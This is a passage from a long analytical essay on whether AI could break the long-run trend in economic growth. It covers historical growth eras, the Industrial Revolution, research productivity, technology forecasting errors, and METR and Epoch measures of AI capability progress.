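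Hanson tested the models by fitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-part sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The three-part version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it put the takeover by industry in 2060. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than dates. Industry was well under way by 1900, though, so the test shows that the method can extend an existing era but not whether it can predict a new one, which is what a forecaster of AI needs to know. The 37-fold figure also includes De Long's rough allowance for new goods, without which output grew about 19-fold.

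Hanson now expects a decline before any new era. He argues that modern societies let capitalism transform production but blocked it from reshaping governance, charity and fertility. He thinks their cultures are now drifting in harmful directions, with low birth rates as the clearest sign. A shrinking population would innovate less. Groups like the Amish, whose numbers have doubled about every 20 years for over a century, could then replace much of modern culture, and industry would have to rise again before digital minds could start a new era. AI able to do nearly all human jobs could prevent the decline if it came first and governments let markets run it, but Hanson expects governments to regulate it too heavily.

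This forecast comes from a theory about culture, and the growth figures neither support nor contradict it. His examples of earlier false starts matter more for the projection. Growth that looked industrial appeared in ancient Greece and Song China and then died out, and the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean gave up settled life for a while some 13,000 to 15,000 years ago. If new eras can fail after they begin, a table of only the successful ones makes the next transition look more certain than it is.

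### How big was Britain's jump?

The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that growth can jump, even if Hanson's other eras are doubtful. Historians disagree about how sudden the jump was. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, says growth in economic efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800 in England. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate he calls "still not particularly fast".

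In July 2026 the economist Matt Clancy compared the jump in growth at the Industrial Revolution with the ordinary variation in growth from year to year. On his figures, annual growth in output per person in the United Kingdom rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.02%. But ten times the earlier average is only 0.7%, and single years with growth that high were already common before the Industrial Revolution. Ten times today's frontier growth rate would be 20%, far outside the normal range of the American economy.

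Clancy therefore measured the jump in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely figures scatter around their average. Dividing the British rise of 0.95 percentage points by the standard deviation of yearly growth before the jump gives its size in standard deviations. Multiplying that by the standard deviation of yearly growth at today's frontier gives the equivalent rise today, and adding this to today's growth rate gives about 2.8%. At that rate, growth that would take a century at 2% would take about 72 years.

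Other ways of applying the British precedent give very different answers. If today's 2% growth rose by the same multiple as Britain's, it would reach 29% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth. If it rose by the same number of percentage points, it would reach about 3%. With Broadberry's figures, the two answers are about 7% and 2.4%. The multiple is the least reliable of these measures because the starting rate was so close to zero. If growth before the jump was 0.03% instead of 0.07%, a difference that would be hard to detect in medieval records, the fifteenfold rise becomes 34-fold. Hanson's speed-ups are also multiples of very slow growth, so they are just as sensitive to small errors.

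Clancy's measure avoids that problem, but it may make the jump look too small. Before the Industrial Revolution, the gains from good years were mostly lost in the bad years that followed. Some economic historians think the main change was that bad years became rarer and milder. Annual growth of 0.07% makes people 7% richer after a century, while 1.02% makes them 2.8 times as rich. Averages over long periods vary much less than single years. If each year's growth is independent of the last, the standard deviation of a 50-year average is about a seventh of the yearly one, so the same jump is about seven times as large relative to the normal variation between half-centuries. Errors in the old yearly estimates also add to their scatter, which makes the jump look smaller still.

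The calculation also doesn't address causes, so it can't show whether AI would have a larger effect than steam. Clancy hasn't ruled out a larger effect. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth once AI is used throughout the economy, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range. His opponent, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, put the chance at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of tasks.

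### Coal, land and labour

Whether AI could cause a larger jump depends partly on what caused the British one. The usual explanation is that machines replaced hand labour, which affected workers unevenly. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution* (2025) reports that output per worker rose while real wages stagnated until the mid-nineteenth century. It also describes how the spinning jenny made yarn cheaper in the 1760s, which raised demand for weavers and their wages. Machines later took over weaving too, ruining the hand-loom weavers.

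*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more important substitution was of coal and steam for land. Before 1800, food, fibre, firewood and fodder for working animals all needed land, and its supply was nearly fixed. Suppose that doubling workers and tools without adding land raises output by only 50%. Output per person then falls by 25%. If the economy needed much less land, the same doubling might raise output by 87%, and output per person would fall by only 7%. Coal takes up little land, so an economy that ran on it could support far more people and machines before land became a constraint.

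Most of the evidence comes from *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 while allowing for the effect of population on wages. They found no productivity growth before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade, or only about 0.5% a year, from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land.

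As evidence, the essay notes that England's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. In medieval times, that much growth would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages only stagnated. Rents should have risen sharply as more people and machines used the same land, but they stayed almost flat. The essay also cites Fernihough and O'Rourke, who found that being near a coalfield drove much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

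The flat rents are the most convincing part of this evidence, but imported cotton, timber and food, all grown on land elsewhere, may also have held rents down. The essay claims that substitution alone could have produced the growth that followed. Bouscasse and colleagues claim less, and they estimate that productivity growth also more than doubled.

In the comparison with AI, labour takes the place of land as the input whose supply can't grow quickly. If AI made up the whole economy and needed no labour, output per person could rise without being limited by population. Short of that extreme, much faster growth would, according to the essay, require AI to produce a large majority of output and its whole supply chain, including chip factories, construction and electricity, to need very little labour. Labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s, and the essay's author knows of no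 serious estimate of how much labour the AI supply chain uses. Labour also has far more uses than farmland, and as incomes rise, spending may shift to work AI doesn't do, such as health care.

The essay calls Britain's growth "explosive", but growth in income per person never reached a tenth of the 30% threshold. After land stopped being the main limit on growth, the supply of workers and capital still limited it. Removing the need for workers would leave capital as the limit, and the essay predicts a gradual effect on growth because capital takes time to accumulate. So the British case supports the idea that growth rises when a technology replaces a scarce input, but it doesn't show that the rise would be fast.

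The land explanation also weakens Hanson's projection. According to the essay, the invention of farming raised productivity about as much as the Industrial Revolution did but left land as important as before. If the two transitions had different causes, there's less reason to expect the next one to resemble either.

### The chance of another break

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) offers a more modest picture of how growth changes. It finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, the percentage growth rate slowly falls, because a fixed amount is a shrinking share of a larger total. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern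 across countries and periods.

According to The Roots of Progress, Philippon briefly suggests that breaks happen at random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% each year. That implies a 12% to 22% chance of at least one break in the next 25 years. Jason Crawford finds the suggestion unsatisfying because growth has sped up so much over the very long run. The estimate also includes breaks like the one around 1930, which did not take American growth off its 2% trend, so it does not give the chance of explosive growth.

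AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* points out that if growth comes in separate eras, as Hanson proposes, growth during the current era should be slower than a continuously accelerating model predicts, with a possible jump to much faster growth later. The pattern gives no useful probability that the jump will come by 2050. A jump would be easy to notice, but a rise like the one Clancy calculated could go undetected for a generation. If growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year, distinguishing an average of 2.8% from 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 25 years.

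On the substitution account, labour's share of income should fall as growth accelerates, and forecasters can watch for this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation and found "no decisive evidence" of one as of 1 July 2026. This is weak evidence against a new era, because a fast-growing sector can grow for a long time before it is large enough to affect economic totals. Hanson's example from the last transition is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

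Revenue from AI data centres is also growing far faster than the economy. According to the LessWrong essay, if that growth continued even to 2030, it would transform the whole economy. But Hanson warns that sectors growing this fast almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. AI's share of output is still small, so its growth so far can't show whether it will be an exception.

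## Steady growth at the technological frontier since about 1870

American income per person has grown at about the same rate through every new technology since 1870, which is the best reason to think that AI won't be an exception. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose formula for discoveries Kremer borrowed, plotted income per person on a scale where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. A line rising 2% a year fits the 150 years of data well, although growth was faster in some decades and slower in others. At that rate, people become about 20 times richer in 150 years.

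This record comes from only the United States, though, which economists use because it became the richest large economy. They would not have picked a country that faltered, so some of the steadiness may come from choosing the country after its success was known. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, notes that growth in England and western Europe has been less steady.

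### The case for business as usual

The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes an essay by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* on what the growth record implies for AI. Some inventions since the 1870s automated parts of research through better instruments and equipment, but even these apparently left the long-run growth rate unchanged. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who had known this in 1970 might well have wrongly predicted much faster growth.

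Steady growth does not necessarily mean that the great inventions had no effect on growth, so it may not mean that AI will have none. One scenario in Jones's lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that the great inventions kept growth from slowing and that AI is the latest to do so. According to Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, earlier general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth. Both can be true if the surges were temporary. Total factor productivity in American business grew 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003, during the computer boom, and 0.6% a year afterwards.

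The second step is to assume that AI resembles the earlier technologies, which Jones's slides list as electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), so after five technologies that left the trend unchanged, the chance that the sixth breaks it is one in seven. The rule starts from even odds, which favours a break, but applying it to AI assumes that AI belongs on the list, and a technology that could do the inventing itself might not. Jones thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate, although he expects the tasks AI does worst to slow the process.

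Davidson gives the steady record more weight for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and gives the long record of acceleration more weight for later dates. He also describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, so their forecasts partly reflect the same steady record.

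### How research turns into growth

To judge whether the trend can continue, we need to know what produced it. The simplest idea production function is

(dA/dt) / A = α · S

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity. The left side is technology's percentage growth rate. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is research productivity, or how much growth each unit of effort produces. The formula counts a fixed percentage increase in productivity as one idea, however high productivity already is.

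If α is constant, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Many growth models assume this. The alternative is that each advance makes the next one harder:

(dA/dt) / A = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly discovery gets harder as technology improves. If β is 1, a team that produces 2% growth a year will produce only 1% after technology doubles. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers yields fewer than twice as many ideas.

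Growth stays constant only if the rise in S^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). In the long run, technology's growth rate therefore equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β.

### Eighteen times the research for the same chip progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether research productivity is constant. They measured research effort as spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For most of the analysis they set λ to 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles the effective research input.

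The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year. The paper adds up semiconductor research at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and finds that it was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The amount of research that produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 therefore produced about 1.9 in 2014. Research productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the research done in 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors about every six weeks.

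The factor of 18 depends on how research spending is measured. It is 8 on the narrowest measure of the industry's research and 26 on the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up into a very large company.

Research productivity has also fallen across the whole American economy, by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that period, while growth in total factor productivity fell by a little under half. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the economy must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The last column of the table is calculated from their estimates of β. Where they made two calculations for a crop, the table gives both.

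| Case | Change in research productivity a year | β | Research effort needed for the same growth rate after the technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% | 4.5 or 7.2 | 23 or 150 times |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% or −6.1% | 3.7 or 6.8 | 13 or 110 times |
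| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% | −0.9 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 6 times |

Chips look worse than the economy as a whole in the second column and far better in the last. Each doubling of the transistor count required only about 15% more research effort, but there were more than 21 doublings, so research productivity fell quickly. Wheat required a much larger increase in research effort for each gain. β is more useful for forecasting, and its value for AI software largely determines whether AI can keep speeding up AI research.

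Progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder, as it did in cancer research. Each publication on a cancer clinical trial was associated with more years of life saved in the mid-1980s than in 1975, but the figure then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

### How much the finding depends on the benchmark

*Should-Read*, a note Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series ran on the paper, asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark at all.

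The objection has merit, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Research productivity in chips has fallen when measured by percentage growth in transistor counts, but it has risen more than 100,000-fold when measured by the number of transistors added. Each doubling now adds over a million times as many transistors to a chip as it did in 1971.

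The benchmark matters much less for the whole economy. The paper's figures imply that total factor productivity roughly tripled over the period while its growth rate nearly halved. The absolute gain each year therefore less than doubled, while research effort rose 23-fold. Even if Philippon is right that productivity naturally grows by fixed amounts, each researcher now contributes far less than in the 1930s.

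Another objection is that growth might come from inventing new kinds of product, even if research on each one has diminishing returns. But research productivity also declines in figures for the whole economy, which include all the new products. Duplicated research can't explain the decline either, since it remains large even when the measured growth of research effort is halved. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that critics also question the measurements, or attribute the pattern to inventions becoming less disruptive. These disputes are more about the size of the decline than whether it happened.

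### A steady rate built from temporary sources

If Bloom and colleagues are right, 2% annual growth depended on research effort continuing to grow. Research effort grew 4.3% a year, and dividing that by a β of 3.4, which measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, gives technological growth of about 1.3% a year. Jones gets the same 1.3% in his breakdown of American growth since the 1950s and attributes the other 0.7 points to education and employment.

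| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it may fade |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of resources going to research | 0.7 | The share can't rise for ever |
| More education | 0.5 | Recent generations have gained little schooling over the one before |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Barriers to women and minorities can only fall so far |
| Growing population | 0.3 | Birth rates are falling |
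| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |

Investment in research, software and similar products rose from about 1% of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6% recently. Another sixfold rise would take it past a third of GDP. If population growth were the only remaining source of income growth, it would add 0.3% a year, and income would double about every 230 years. Kremer estimated a much larger effect from population growth.

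Some of the slowdown may already have started. Research employment in the United States grew 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. Jones also sees sources of growth that could last for decades. China and India each have as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and women's share of American inventors was still only 12% in 2020, up from 4% in 1976.

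So growth without AI would probably fall below 2%, although nobody knows how soon. If it would otherwise have fallen to 1%, an AI boom that kept it at 2% would contribute as much as all other sources of growth together, but a chart of income per person would show nothing unusual.

### If AI supplies the researchers

The same formula can show how fast technology might advance if AI systems joined the research workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets β at 2.4 and λ at 3/4, so that 4% annual growth in research effort produces today's 1.25% annual growth in technology. It then assumes that effective research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after AI's contribution matches that of people. On these assumptions, technology becomes about 50 times as advanced over the decade, which would take more than 300 years at the present rate.

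This result depends heavily on how fast the AI workforce grows. By the same formula, a fivefold rise spread over the whole decade would leave technology only about 21% more advanced, compared with 13% on the old trend. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. No human workforce has grown nearly that fast. But they caution that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, in which case the number of AI researchers would grow more slowly.

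The projection also depends on λ. Copies of one system may pursue the same ideas, in which case extra copies add little. If λ were 1/4 for AI researchers and everything else stayed the same, a fivefold yearly rise would only double the level of technology in ten years. That would still be about 55 years of progress at the present rate, but far fewer than 300.

Early evidence on duplication is mixed. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption narrows the range of topics studied by 4.6% and reduces engagement between scientists by 22%. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that each breakthrough in AI, from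 the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to large language models, made more new ideas possible, but researchers then used them up faster than before. Those researchers were people crowding into one field, and identical machines could duplicate each other's work even more.

### Gordon's great inventions and what the statistics miss

The economist Robert Gordon expects growth to slow for a different reason. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of the century after 1870 were exceptional and that many could happen only once, such as bringing running water to cities or raising the speed of travel from that of a horse to that of a jet. According to Bloom and colleagues, he sees the strong productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip and thinks growth will at best return to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996. *Draft for comment*, an essay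 on an online forum about progress, contrasts him with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks America has used up its easy gains but expects a recovery.

Gordon's claim about the past is better supported than his forecast. Some past gains can't be repeated, but that doesn't show that no others remain, and someone in 1870 could not have listed the inventions that followed. His forecast is at least testable, because he has a bet on it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* explains that Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. He had not yet claimed victory when the essay appeared. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that output per hour also rises when firms cut surplus hours after a downturn,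 so the recent improvement may not last. Syverson (2026) compared AI adoption across industries with their contributions to productivity growth and found mixed results.

Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, a steeper drop than in business as a whole. Jones uses this to test the usual reply to Gordon, that output statistics miss much of what new technology brings, especially free services such as search engines and social media. Economists traditionally regard manufacturing as the best-measured part of the economy, and unmeasured online services can't explain a slowdown there.

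The reply also holds only if the statistics miss more gains now than they used to. Nordhaus's work on lighting suggests that they also missed large gains in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when Gordon's great inventions were spreading. Adding the missing gains to both periods would raise growth in both and might widen the gap between them.

Poor measurement makes steady GDP growth weaker evidence of steady technological change. Health is the clearest example, because GDP counts spending on medicine but not the extra years people live. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. Even if it did, income per person could keep growing at 2% a year.

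## Measured AI progress and how far its trends can be extended

Because output statistics miss much of what a new technology does, many AI forecasts start from the technology's own performance. Performance curves in other fields have often stayed smooth for decades, even when nobody could say where the next improvement would come from. Forecasters can extend such a curve further when the record is long and has little noise, and when the inputs behind it can keep growing.

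### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, use a general version in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year:

p = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and μ is the yearly rate of change. For solar panels μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. For transistors it is −0.50.

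The engineer Theodore Wright found a different regularity in 1936 while studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under what is now called Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. If the share is 20% and the first plane costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth about $51,000. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright attributed falling labour costs to workers' growing experience and better tools. He studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, but later researchers applied his law to whole technologies.

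The two laws give the same forecast as long as cumulative output grows at a constant rate. If that growth slows, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old pace, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. So far the difference has mattered little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. The difference could matter more for AI, because the spending behind recent progress cannot keep growing this fast for long.

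### How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond tested how well Moore's law predicts technology costs. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each year in a record, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

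In their model, each year's cost (on a logarithmic scale) equals last year's cost plus the usual change plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage doubles the price of solar panels this year, next year's forecast starts from the doubled price, whereas an ordinary trend line assumes that the price will return to the line. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is proportional to

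τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks piling up. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, an error that every further year multiplies. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large.

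The squared errors in the real data were about twice what this version predicts. Bad years tend to follow bad years, and a formula that allows for this matched the errors across nearly the whole range from one to 20 years.

In the solar example, a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after its price had fallen about 10% a year for 33 years, with a yearly standard deviation of about 15%. Ten more years of the same trend would multiply the price by e^(−1), which gives a median forecast of $0.30. The full formula gives a standard deviation of 0.73 in the logarithm of the price. Two standard deviations are 1.46, and e^1.46 is about 4.3, so dividing and multiplying the median by 4.3 gives a 95% band of about $0.07 to $1.30. The table shows the same calculation for one and 20 years.

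| Years ahead | Median price per watt | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 |

Even with 33 years of data and a clear trend, the ten-year forecast gives about a one in twelve chance that panels will cost more at the end of the ten years than at the start.

Technologies that improve faster also have noisier records. By the same formula, the error band for a ten-year forecast extends a factor of ten above and below the forecast for transistors. For DNA sequencing, which has a record of only 13 years of very fast and erratic progress, the factor is more than ten thousand, although the formula is only approximate for such a short record. The AI measures below also have short records and very fast progress, so their error bands are probably closer to those for DNA sequencing than to those for solar panels.

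The study may still make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide which to drop, and excluded the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. There was also some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

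### How often technologies jump off trend

A model of many small shocks implies that sudden leaps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched for such leaps and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. If a metric has been rising two units a year and an invention adds 200 units at once, the jump counts as 100 years of progress.

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, each produced a clear jump worth over a century of progress. These figures are upper limits on how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain them. On average, a trend had about a 1% chance per decade of a clear century-sized jump, though long stretches of poorly recorded early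 history lower that figure.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the jumps happened. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, because of newly discovered physics and enormous spending. Other jumps came from steady progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 or so miles. When one did, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted this jump.

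Some AI advances have come far ahead of the previous trend, while others have not. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. But Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, calculate that AlphaFold arrived about 50 years earlier than the trend implied. Accuracy on the hardest proteins in a regular prediction contest rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that pace it would have reached AlphaFold's level in the 2070s. A straight line through 22 years of slow progress is a crude baseline, but no reasonable trend line through those results would have predicted AlphaFold within a few years.

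Some inventions matter more for changing the rate of later progress than for the immediate jump they bring. Western Europe's output of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. The main dispute about recent AI progress is over a similar change in its rate.

### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals set the length of most of them by doing them against the clock. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

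chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, and the system usually works several times faster than a person.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
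| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, so the rise to Opus 4.6 is slightly steeper than the table shows.

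The estimated doubling time for horizons depends on the starting year. In the January data, horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies have been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and that this share can't keep multiplying once it is large.

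The test also changed. The January version has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 hours on the larger suite, but METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also cites an older figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for the same system.

### What the horizons leave out

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the most recent entry, Mythos Preview in May 2026, is already at that limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of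 machine-learning tasks. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

The fitted curve can also distort the horizon. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Estimates of task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of METR's alternative methods lower recent 50% horizons, but the results fall within its published error ranges, which often span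 a factor of two either way.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. In METR's formula the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, and a β of about 0.6 reproduces this gap. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, so horizons at the highest reliability would trail the 50% horizon by years.

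The tasks also differ from most jobs in that they are self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer could follow and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. So a 12-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in 12 hours than to what an experienced employee could do in that time on a familiar project.

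### The Epoch index and the break in 2024

Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best systems reach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one long scale. They assumed that a system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the score responds to the gap between them, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. The benchmarks can be compared because some systems were tested on several of them. Fitting the model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The research group Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

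Capability at the frontier rose 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling the team had set as its threshold for an acceleration. The test also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when the team ran it on artificial data that had none. However, METR's time horizons suggest a similar change of pace in 2024, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

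The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every system that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the estimated break in the trend came several months before the first of them. Either the estimated date is slightly too early or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

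Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the index's rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a rise of about 16 points a year. These similar rates fit a single speed-up in 2024 better than a continuing acceleration.

### Tests that ran out in months

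Scores on individual tests rose much faster over the same period. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier exhausted. Epoch had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise of that size.

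ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored 0.5% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the system's working memory. The 62.7% score is the like-for-like comparison with the earlier results, and it leaves room for improvement.

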